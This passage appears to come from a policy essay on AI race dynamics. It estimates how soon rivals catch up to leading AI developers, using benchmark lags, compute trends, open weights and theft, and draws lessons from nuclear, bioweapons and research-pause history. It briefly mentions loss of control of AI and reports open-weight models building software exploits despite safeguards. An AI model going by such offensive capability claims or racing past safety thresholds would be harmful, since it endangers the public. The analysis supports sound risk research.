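The order can also change quickly. Between the winter 2025 edition and the next, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A developer that plans to wait for years cannot assume today's gap will last.

The gap may be narrowing partly because careful developers are lowering their standards. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as they approach danger thresholds, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. All four also once banned military uses of their systems and have gradually reversed those bans. When a careful developer lowers its standards to match its rivals, a rival's version adds less risk compared with its own. This weakens the case for crossing a threshold first, even though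 the world is in more danger.

### Can a rival borrow the careful developer's safety work?

The gap would also narrow, and for a better reason, if rivals adopted the careful developer's safety methods. If published methods lowered the rival's step risk in the earlier example from 30% to 25%, the best wait would grow from about two years to almost four, and the chance of a good outcome would rise from 76% to 78%. A developer that publishes its safety methods can therefore wait longer, as long as the rival doesn't respond by crossing sooner.

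In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom says openness about safety methods is plausibly good for both present and future people. He is more worried about openness in source code, basic science and perhaps capabilities, because it could leave competitors closer together when advanced AI arrives. The winner might then be unable to use any safety method that causes delay or limits performance.

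That last point also limits how much a careful developer can achieve by publishing. A rival has every reason to adopt a method that has no drawbacks for it, but in a close race it is much less likely to adopt one that takes six months or makes the system noticeably less useful, however freely the developer shares it. Bostrom's paper is theoretical and does not measure how often competitors adopt each other's safety methods, so it cannot show how far *q* would fall.

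Ideas can spread easily between developers. When Bostrom was writing, researchers at the leading companies regularly presented their work at conferences and posted it online, and staff and interns carried ideas from one employer to another. But knowledge about capabilities spreads in the same ways, so a developer that shares its research to make a rival safer may also help the rival catch up.

### Accidents and control

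Many people who fear a rival's AI expect it to work properly and give power to a government or company they distrust. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) separates this fear from the fear of accidents. It lists three dangers of a race between the United States and China: that a rival gets ahead, that the race leads to war, and that humanity loses control of the AI. The first danger depends on who wins, but loss of control could happen whoever wins and would leave the winner with no more control than the loser.

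The enmity term makes it possible to see how much each worry contributes. If a developer counts a rival's success as a fraction *e* of a catastrophe, then the extra loss it expects when the rival crosses instead of itself is

*(q − p) + e(1 − q)*

The first part is the difference in accident risk. The second is the harm the developer sees in a rival's success, multiplied by the chance that the rival succeeds.

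With step risks of 25% for the developer and 30% for the rival, and enmity at 0.3, the accident part is 5 points and the control part is 21, so about four-fifths of the total is unrelated to safety. Even if the rival's step risk were only 10%, the total would be 12 points, and the developer would prefer its own crossing at 25%. It would be wrong to present that preference as a concern about accidents, because the rival's version would be much safer.

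It can be reasonable to care who holds the power, but evidence about safety practice, such as the grades above, bears only on the accident part. A claim about control needs evidence about what the rival would do with a working system and whether anyone could restrain it. The two parts also call for different remedies, since better testing would not limit a government's power, and a faulty system would still be faulty under an agreement to share power.

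The danger of war comes from racing itself, so it belongs in neither part and counts against hurrying, whichever side would build the safer system. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could push states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and make them fear that the balance of power was shifting against them.

Sharing safety methods with a rival reduces the accident part but increases the control part, because the rival becomes more likely to succeed. If sharing lowers the rival's step risk from 30% to 20%, the accident part falls by 10 points and the control part rises by 3. A developer that worries about both should still share, as long as it would prefer the rival's success to a catastrophe and sharing does not lead the rival to cross sooner.

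## How soon could another developer catch up?

The rival term depends on the rival rate as well as the excess risk. Nobody can observe the rival rate directly because no developer has crossed yet, but researchers can measure the *lead*, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. Several groups now do this for AI, mostly by comparing models that the public can use.

### Chinese and American models

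In late 2026, the best Chinese models were about six to seven months behind the best American ones, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which draws on several groups' estimates. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, puts the gap at six and a half months.

According to ChinaTalk, the most thorough work on the gap between American and Chinese models comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it calculates how long ago the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model did that day, counting scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first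 passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

The lag between Chinese and American models grows each day until a better Chinese model narrows it. In Epoch AI's scores for 2026, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached 151.6 when it came out on 20 April. The best American score was last that low on 17 November 2025, the day before Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. The lag was five months on the day K2.6 came out. No better Chinese model had appeared by late May, so the lag had grown to more than six months.

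For a developer deciding how long to wait, the low end of the range matters more than the average. Based on Epoch's record up to the end of 2025, a developer could be nearly sure of a lead of about four months.

The choice of tests can change the estimated lag by half a year. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found it about eight months behind the frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about two months behind. DeepSeek estimated the lag at three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

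CAISI's method comes from exam research. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions, and gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *d*. The chance that the model solves the task is then

*1 / (1 + e^(d − θ))*

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compared V4 Pro with older American models. The closest match was OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. The newest American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, was far ahead. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

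CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer, but it committed to its list of tests in advance, and some of them are private. On one private test, in which models rewrite software tools in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public test of software engineering, the scores were much closer, at 74% and 81%. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so estimates of the lag based on those tests are probably too short.

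A change to another index supports the same conclusion. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, revised its index in October so that 60% of it comes from private test sets or held-out answers. After the revision, the gap between the best closed model and the best *open-weight* model, one whose files anyone can download, grew from 3 points to 12. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

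Hacking tests are more direct evidence of danger than general scores. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart ran in July on Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best models. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so with an average of 20.

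The two institutes reported scores but did not convert them into a time lag. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire took their results to mean that Kimi K3 was about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Barry later found a similar lag for Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a version of Epoch's index limited to cyber tasks.

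The gap between American and Chinese developers may be growing. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projected that it could reach nine months, because the US had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers had made their models harder to copy. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best American model then scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, compared with 58 and 46 a month earlier. Most of that change came from one American release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

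### Why Stanford found almost no gap

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Business Today reports that Anthropic's top model led by 2.7% in March 2026. A small gap in scores is compatible with a lag of several months, because Stanford compared scores on the same date, while Epoch compares the dates on which models reached the same score.

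A small difference in scores can represent a lot of time. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-month lag corresponds to about 8 points. When the leader scores 157, that is a gap of only 5%. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the same 8 points would be a gap of 14%. Converting Stanford's 2.7% into months would require knowing how quickly scores were rising on the measure it used.

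Many tests also have a ceiling, so two models can score almost the same on them and still differ widely on harder tests. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%.

Stanford and Epoch disagree about who has been ahead. According to Stanford's report, American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025. On Epoch's index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and R1 scored about 3 points below OpenAI's o1, released a month earlier. Epoch's kind of measure is more useful for deciding whether to wait, because the developer needs to know how many months it has before another catches up.

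### Companies in the same country

An American company that pauses alone has to worry first about other American companies, which are much closer behind than foreign developers are. Epoch's scores show that no model stays in the lead for long.

| Model with the top score | Company | Released | Score | Days on top |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 23 |
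| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 49 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro then took the lead on 23 April with 159.4. The five models before it had each led for a month on average. The margins are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the exact order is partly luck and the companies were close to level.

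When GPT-5.5 Pro came out, the best public models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta were about 3 to 4 points behind it. At 14 points a year, that is a lag of roughly two to four months. By late October the top two companies were even closer, with Anthropic's best model scoring 58 on Artificial Analysis's index and OpenAI's scoring 57. Google's best model scored 50.

How long the lead is depends on who pauses. If one company stops, its closest competitor may need only weeks to catch up. If the US government stopped every American company, the relevant lead would be their longer one over China.

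These comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. To account for unreleased models, ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead, which would make it eight or nine months.

Accounting for unreleased models could widen or narrow the apparent gap between two American companies. If two companies are level, each holds its models back for three months, and each compares its own unreleased model with the other's public one, both will think they are three months ahead. A secret government project wouldn't appear in any of these rankings.

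### From months to yearly rates

The rule for when to cross depends on how likely a rival is to cross in a given period, and we can't get that from a lag in months alone. The most direct evidence would be forecasts of which developer will reach a dangerous capability first and by how much, but very few people have published such forecasts with probabilities.

One of the closest comes from Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models. As The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported, he gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic in the next three to five years. If the chance is the same every year, a 20% chance over three years means that the yearly chance *x* satisfies

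*(1 − x)³ = 0.8*

which gives about 7%. Spread over five years, the yearly chance is about 4%. Lin's estimate therefore amounts to at most 4 to 7% a year.

Others at the same conference in Beijing were less precise. Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years. If he meant a 50% chance by then, that works out to between 13% and 21% a year. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, warned that the gap might be widening.

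The historical record is too short to show which of them is closer. No Chinese model took the lead on Epoch's index from 2023 to 2025, but even if the chance of one doing so had been 20% a year, there would still have been about a 51% chance of none doing so in those three years.

More importantly, Lin was forecasting whether a Chinese company would overtake leaders that keep advancing, which helps predict who would reach a dangerous capability first if nobody waited. If a developer has already reached that capability and is waiting to go further, a rival only has to reach the same point. A rival seven months behind would get there in about seven months if it kept up its pace, although tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) stress in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the gap might change if American companies slowed down.

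Confusing the two quantities can change the decision. In the earlier example where the rival's step risk stays at 30%, a developer that used Lin's upper limit as the rival rate would conclude that it should wait between six and nine years. If the rival instead crosses at a constant rate, taking seven months on average, the developer should act immediately.

Neither constant rate fits a rival whose lag has been measured. If the lag is unlikely to be less than four months, a developer facing only that rival should plan to act after about four months, unless its safety work is going unusually fast or the rival seems likely to stop and do its own safety work. An American company with a domestic competitor a few weeks behind has far less time.

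### How falling costs bring in more developers

A lag measures how close the nearest followers are. Over a longer wait, the number of followers also matters, and that number depends largely on how much computing power the technology needs. As researchers find better methods, the same capability takes less computing power.

If the amount needed falls by a factor of *f* each year, a developer with *1/k* of the computing power that the leader used can match the leader's result after

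*ln k / ln f*

years. The table shows the wait for two possible rates.

| Follower's computing power, compared with what the leader used | Need falls threefold a year | Need falls sixfold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A third | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| A tenth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| A hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

The sixfold column also applies to a follower that doubles its computing power each year while better methods cut the amount it needs to a third. The two gains multiply, so the follower can catch up faster than it could with either one alone.

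According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculates that the top US companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. If followers could rely only on a threefold yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given capability, they would take 2.5 years to overcome a sixteenfold disadvantage. A 13-month lead implies an improvement of about 13-fold a year from all sources combined.

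That is far more than the threefold rate, probably because it also reflects growth in the leaders' computing power. Thirteen months ago, the leaders had fewer chips as well as worse methods. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The size of the disadvantage also depends on whether one compares countries or top companies. Bogaart and colleagues find that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. This is less than half the ratio between the top companies. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, though the Institute for Progress had already counted those chips.

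The actual lag is about half those 13 months, partly because followers learn from the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* sees little reason to expect companies with less computing power to find new methods faster than their richer rivals, since many of the most notable innovations came from OpenAI and Google. But a follower can copy an innovation without running all the failed experiments that led to it. This shortens the lag for every company that can copy, including ones that could never have led.

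The cost of catching up would fall sharply during a long pause. Suppose the first dangerous system needs $1 billion of computing power. If the cost of the same capability fell to a third each year, it would be about $37 million after three years. If it fell to a sixth each year, it would be less than $5 million, which many companies could afford.

A wait until 2040, as the AI Futures Project proposes, leaves fourteen years for costs to fall. Today's pace may not last that long, but even if costs fell by only a third each year, the $1 billion system would cost about $3.4 million by the end. The rival rate would probably rise during the wait unless governments controlled access to chips or prevented research that reduces the number of chips needed. A model with a constant rate would therefore understate the risk in the later years.

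### Open weights and theft

A developer can skip the cost of training a model if it can get the weights of one that somebody else has trained. The weights are the numbers that an AI model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back or make users keep its safeguards in place.

The lag of open-weight models measures how long only a few companies have a capability. Epoch found that open models were on average four months behind the best closed models from January to May 2026. This figure counts an open model as having caught up if its score could plausibly be as high, given the uncertainty. If catching up requires a higher estimated score, the lag is six months.

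The longer figure looks more realistic. The average difference in scores was 8 points, or almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch also warns that its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed companies do not always release their best work.

Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. The UK and US institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop such attacks. Neither model is close to superintelligent, but through them a dangerous skill is becoming available to people who could not have trained the models themselves.

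If the technology is dangerous to anyone who runs it, publishing the weights may itself amount to taking the dangerous step. Everyone with enough hardware could then run the model, not just a handful of developers, and a careful developer's lead over the next company would no longer matter much. However, developers can choose not to publish their weights. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba has kept its larger Qwen 4 model closed, and other companies could do the same before their models became that dangerous.

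Theft can remove the lag even when the leader keeps its weights private. ChinaTalk lists stolen weights and secrets among the ways Chinese companies could benefit from American work. A thief who takes only a research method still has to train a model, but anyone with enough hardware can run stolen weights. The theft may also go undetected, and the leader would then still believe it was months ahead.

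This creates a problem for Bostrom's suggestion that a leader should build the dangerous system first and then use its lead to study it. A leader that follows this plan has a system worth stealing throughout the pause. It can accept only a small monthly chance of being overtaken, and that includes the chance that somebody steals the system and uses it. Poor security can therefore make waiting too risky even if no competitor is close to building its own version.

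### Adding up many developers

The formula from the unilateralist's curse also applies to yearly chances of crossing. If each developer has a 5% chance each year and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of five crosses in a given year is about 23%. With ten developers, it is about 40%. Over five years, the chance is about 72% for five developers and 92% for ten. Even if each developer's yearly chance were only 1%, the chance that at least one of fifty crosses in a single year would be 39%.

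These sums treat developers' decisions as independent, but they are not. Developers use similar methods and buy many of the same chips, so a breakthrough may bring several of them close to building the same system at once. A new law or a frightening accident might make several of them stop together. As the previous section noted, they may also share mistaken beliefs about the risk.

Such links can make a large difference even when each developer's chance stays the same. Suppose nobody can cross without a particular breakthrough, which has a 10% chance of arriving in a given year. If it arrives, every developer learns of it at once and each has a 50% chance of crossing that year. Each developer's overall chance of crossing in a given year is still 5%.

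| Number of developers | Chance that at least one crosses, if independent | Chance if all depend on the same breakthrough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |

In the last column, going from five developers to ten makes almost no difference, because they all need the same breakthrough. In that situation, multiplying separate estimates for each company will overstate the danger. Assuming that the estimates stay the same as the field grows can understate it. If having ten developers in the race made each of them hurry, raising its yearly chance from 5% to 7%, the yearly chance that at least one of them crossed independently would be 52% instead of 40%.

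## What does the record of earlier dangerous technologies show?

Measurements of a developer's lead suggest how soon a rival could act, but most of the evidence on whether it would act is historical. Since 1945, states and scientists have held back from dangerous technologies several times, and the record often shows who went ahead anyway and how long everyone else took to notice.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

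The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in 1945. According to Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear*, at least seven more states have tested since: the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Most observers believe that Israel has had nuclear weapons since the 1960s. South Africa built a small arsenal in the 1980s and dismantled it in the 1990s. Counting Israel and South Africa, nine states have followed the United States in 81 years, an average of one every nine years. Nine states, including the United States, have nuclear weapons today.

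Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than President Kennedy feared. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, Kennedy (1963) said there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. His figures for 1975 imply about one new nuclear state a year. Only China, Israel and India became nuclear powers in those twelve years, which is about a quarter of that rate.

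Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and said these things might happen "unless we are successful", so it would be unfair to treat his warning as a simple forecasting error. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, a 2017 article, describes the feared spread as a partly self-defeating prophecy, because governments that expected many new nuclear states worked hard to prevent them. The slow spread is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if nobody had tried to stop it.

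For a careful developer, the first follower matters more than the ninth. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, with help from spies inside the American project. By then, the American success had already shown that the bomb worked. The Soviet test therefore shows how fast a determined state can follow a leader, but not how long the Soviet Union would have taken to go first if the United States had held back.

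Most states never tried to build nuclear weapons. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, and 10 of them acquired deliverable weapons. Published summaries of his paper disagree on whether 16 or 17 of the 31 launched a programme. About a third of the countries that explored the idea ended up with weapons, compared with around 60%, on either count, of those that launched a programme.

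The choice between those figures matters a lot for AI. Assuming an average of about 150 states over the whole period, any given state had a less than 0.1% chance of acquiring the bomb each year. That rate would be very misleading if applied to an AI company's competitors, because nearly all of them are already running the equivalent of a launched programme.

### Why some states built the bomb

Political scientists have studied these choices with *hazard models*, which estimate how a state's circumstances change its yearly chance of moving towards a nuclear weapon. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided proliferation into three stages. They found that it was strongly associated with economic development, outside military threats, weak ties to the world economy, and the lack of a promise of protection from a great power.

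Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, distinguish between starting a nuclear weapons programme and possessing a weapon. In a model published the following year, they found that security concerns and technological capability helped determine which states started programmes, while economic capability and domestic politics mattered more for which states ended up with weapons. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, were less likely to start a programme, but the treaty had not deterred proliferation across the international system. One possible explanation is that the states least interested in a bomb joined most readily.

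These models are better at explaining which states go ahead than at predicting how many will. Researchers at PNNL, an American national laboratory, built a forecasting model and tested it on past years, using Singh and Way's categories as the right answers, because so few states are in any stage of proliferation at one time. They acknowledged that the final models were not perfectly calibrated. Researchers disagree even about the causes. Jo and Gartzke thought that others had greatly exaggerated the role of domestic politics in proliferation decisions, while Way and Weeks (2012) challenged the consensus that political institutions hardly matter.

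Foreign help is another cause, and the one most like the spread of AI know-how. Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb*, found that transfers of sensitive nuclear technology are an important factor in which states get nuclear weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (2009), which uses data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements, found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear assistance are also more likely to start and complete weapons programmes, especially if they face a security threat.

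The 2017 article on nuclear energy programmes disputes how much civilian technology adds to the danger, partly because an open civilian programme makes secret weapons work easier to detect. *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, a review of this literature, concludes that researchers still do not know with confidence how civilian nuclear power affects the acquisition of weapons. It also warns that the data on who ran weapons programmes may be inaccurate and incomplete.

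### The nuclear test moratorium

The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it was halting nuclear tests on its own. The United States and Britain kept testing. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for one year if the other two did the same, with talks on a permanent ban to begin on 31 October. All three countries held last-minute tests in September and October, according to Burr and Montford (2003) in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. The Soviet pause had therefore lasted about six months.

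The joint moratorium lasted 34 months. France was not part of it and tested its first bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960, according to Atomic Archive, when the three participating countries had refrained from testing for just over 15 months. The moratorium continued after the French test but ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during the crisis over West Berlin. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks later but did not test in the atmosphere again until the following spring.

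"Breach" is a slightly strong word for the Soviet tests, since Eisenhower's original offer of a moratorium covered only one year. The tests were large explosions, which are hard to hide. In 1958 a conference of experts had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons.

The pause does not seem to have reduced total testing. The three countries held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, or about 38 a year. The two superpowers then tested more than 200 weapons within 16 months in 1961 and 1962. Averaged over the four years from 1959 to 1962, that is more than 50 a year, though this figure also includes underground tests.

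The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and its three original parties have kept to it for 63 years. China and France refused to sign, and China tested in the atmosphere 14 months later. A ban is easier to keep when it leaves another way to do most of the same work, and this treaty still allowed underground tests. Burr and Montford argue that it helped the superpowers develop their arsenals, because underground testing became routine.

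In August 1985, as in 1958, the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing on its own and the United States kept testing. The Soviet government announced in February 1987 that it would end its moratorium because the United States had tested throughout it, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists.

### A programme hidden under a treaty

The Soviet Union committed the worst known violation of a weapons ban when it broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had helped to write. In November 1969 the United States unexpectedly announced that it would end its offensive biological weapons programme, and it destroyed its stockpiles over the next few years. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Britain's draft had included inspections and a ban on research, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed both.

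Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, while the Biological Weapons Convention was being finalised. The Soviet Union was therefore in breach of the treaty from the day it took effect. At its height the programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of which could start producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

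Outsiders doubted Soviet compliance early on, and their doubts grew after anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. Confirmation came only in October 1989, fourteen and a half years after the treaty took effect, when a senior scientist defected to Britain. CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, identifies him as Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's four major civilian-run institutes. The Guardian (2001) reported in its obituary that he had long been unaware that his own work broke the treaty. If a director could be unaware of the violation, foreign governments could easily miss it too.

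The Soviet breach continued after it was detected. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close the programme, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992. According to The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)*, Yeltsin, who had been the local party boss during the Sverdlovsk outbreak, also confirmed its cause. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, and Leitenberg says nobody knows whether or when the programme fully ended.

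Nearly every line of research in the later Soviet programme had been visible in the American one before 1969, and the Soviets learned from books and carelessly published technical reports. The leader's abandoned work thus helped the rival that kept going. The United States also used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that an American programme secretly continued. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that this had not affected the Soviet decision to break the treaty. Even so, a country that wants its rival to believe it has stopped should not spread false claims that it is continuing.

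### Pauses by scientists

Scientists have also agreed to stop certain experiments, usually without a law requiring it. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and could spread DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals.

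The pause lasted about seven months, until scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed in February 1975 that most of the work could resume under safety rules. Nobody is known to have broken the pause, but in 1977 a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules that replaced it by using a bacterial plasmid that the US authorities had not yet certified. The journal *Science* made this public some months later.

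In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. Two laboratories had already done such experiments with ferrets, and their plans to publish the results had caused alarm. The pause lasted a year, and no signatory is known to have broken it. The people most able to do the work had agreed to stop, so this case is very different from a pause that capable rivals don't join.

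Human germline editing, which changes the DNA of embryos in a way that their descendants can inherit, was not confined to a closed group of laboratories. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use the method to start a pregnancy before it was safe and had broad public support. Their declaration was not binding and did not apply to a specific list of laboratories.

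Less than three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui used gene editing to produce twin girls. Journalists revealed the births within weeks, in November 2018. But he had begun recruiting couples in 2017, and several scientists abroad knew about his plans and did not raise a public alarm. His work was widely regarded as reckless, because the edits did not match the natural mutation he was trying to copy and the children had no medical need for them. This is the clearest case in the record of someone going ahead with a more dangerous version of a technology than the scientists who waited would have used.

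| Restraint | Who held back | Who first went ahead | When others knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | United States, Britain, Soviet Union | France, an outsider, after 15 months | At once |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Researchers worldwide, by request | Nobody known, in 7 months | |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States, Britain, Soviet Union at first | China, an outsider, after 14 months | At once |
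| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Most non-nuclear states, over time | India, an outsider, after 4 years | At once |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | United States, Britain, Soviet Union and others | Soviet Union, a member, from the start | After 14.5 years |
| H5N1 pause, 2012 | 39 researchers | Nobody known, in 12 months | |
| Germline editing statement, 2015 | Scientists, by a conference statement | He Jiankui, an outsider, after 3 years | Within weeks of the births |

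Of the five countries that went ahead with nuclear weapons while others held back, four stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in its early years. An essay on Bunk, a history website, identifies them as India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, all of which had nuclear weapons at some point. The fifth, North Korea, joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. A careful developer should therefore worry at least as much about who has not joined a pause as about whether its members will cheat.

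### Estimating a rate from very few events

The simplest estimate of a yearly rate is the number of breaches divided by the number of years observed. If there have been no breaches, this gives zero, which is clearly too optimistic. A common remedy is to add half a breach:

*rate = (breaches + 0.5) / years observed*

The half comes from the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption in Bayesian statistics. Its effect on the estimate shrinks as events accumulate. For an agreement that has gone 40 years without a breach, the estimate is 0.5 divided by 40, or 1.25% a year. One breach in that time would raise the estimate to 3.75%.

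Such an estimate has a large uncertainty. If breaches happen at a constant yearly rate *h*, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is *e^(−hT)*. That chance drops to 5% when *hT* is about 3, so a simple 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/*T*. After 40 years without a breach, the bound is 7.5% a year, six times the estimate.

That range is wide enough to leave the developer unsure how long to wait, even after forty years of perfect behaviour. In the earlier example where the rival's step risk stays at 30%, the best wait is about 18 years if the rival rate is 1.25% a year, and about six years if it is 7.5%.

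There appears to be no published data set of broken research pauses comparable to Bleek's record of nuclear programmes, so this section relies on the table above. The rate calculated from it depends almost entirely on what one counts.

| What counts as an event | Events | Years observed | Yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anybody goes ahead, in all seven cases | 5 | 11 | 49% |
| A member defects, leaving out germline editing | 3 | 176 | 2% |
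| A signatory or addressee breaks one of the two laboratory pauses | 0 | 1.6 | 31% |

The top row covers the years in each case until the first person or state goes ahead. The second row includes two defections by the Soviet Union (resuming tests and its biological weapons) and one by North Korea. It covers each treaty's years up to the present, even after a breach. It excludes germline editing because there were no members who could defect.

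The bottom row shows how little a short, clean record proves. No one breached the recombinant DNA or H5N1 pauses, but together they lasted only 19 months. That record is compatible with any rate up to the upper bound of almost two breaches a year.

In the same example, a developer that used 2% as its rival rate would plan to wait more than 14 years, while one that used 49% would cross immediately. The 49% figure is closer to the definition of the rival rate, which includes outsiders. The 2% figure is appropriate only if every capable developer has joined the agreement and outsiders cannot catch up while it lasts.

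### Problems with the estimate

Much of the gap between these rates comes from the choice of cases, which is not random. People remember broken pauses. They also tend to call for a pause when somebody is about to go ahead, while research that everybody quietly dropped leaves no agreement to count. If the two solo Soviet test pauses were moved to the top row, where rivals were going ahead from the start, the rate would rise from 49% to 58% or more, depending on how one counts. Adding a few forgotten successes would lower it.

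Secret breaches make the record look better than it is. In September 1989, an observer who insisted on proof would have counted fourteen and a half years of compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and estimated a breach rate of about 3.4% a year, although the Soviet Union had never complied. If breaches typically stay hidden that long, the most recent fourteen and a half years of any clean record provide almost no evidence of compliance. A 40-year record then contains only about 25 useful years, which raises the estimated breach rate from 1.25% to 2% a year and its upper bound from 7.5% to about 12%.

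The risk of late detection for AI depends on whether a forbidden project would be as visible as a nuclear test or as easy to hide as a biological laboratory. Late detection also affects whether parties have a reason to comply, since a party that cheats for years without being caught gains most of what it wanted.

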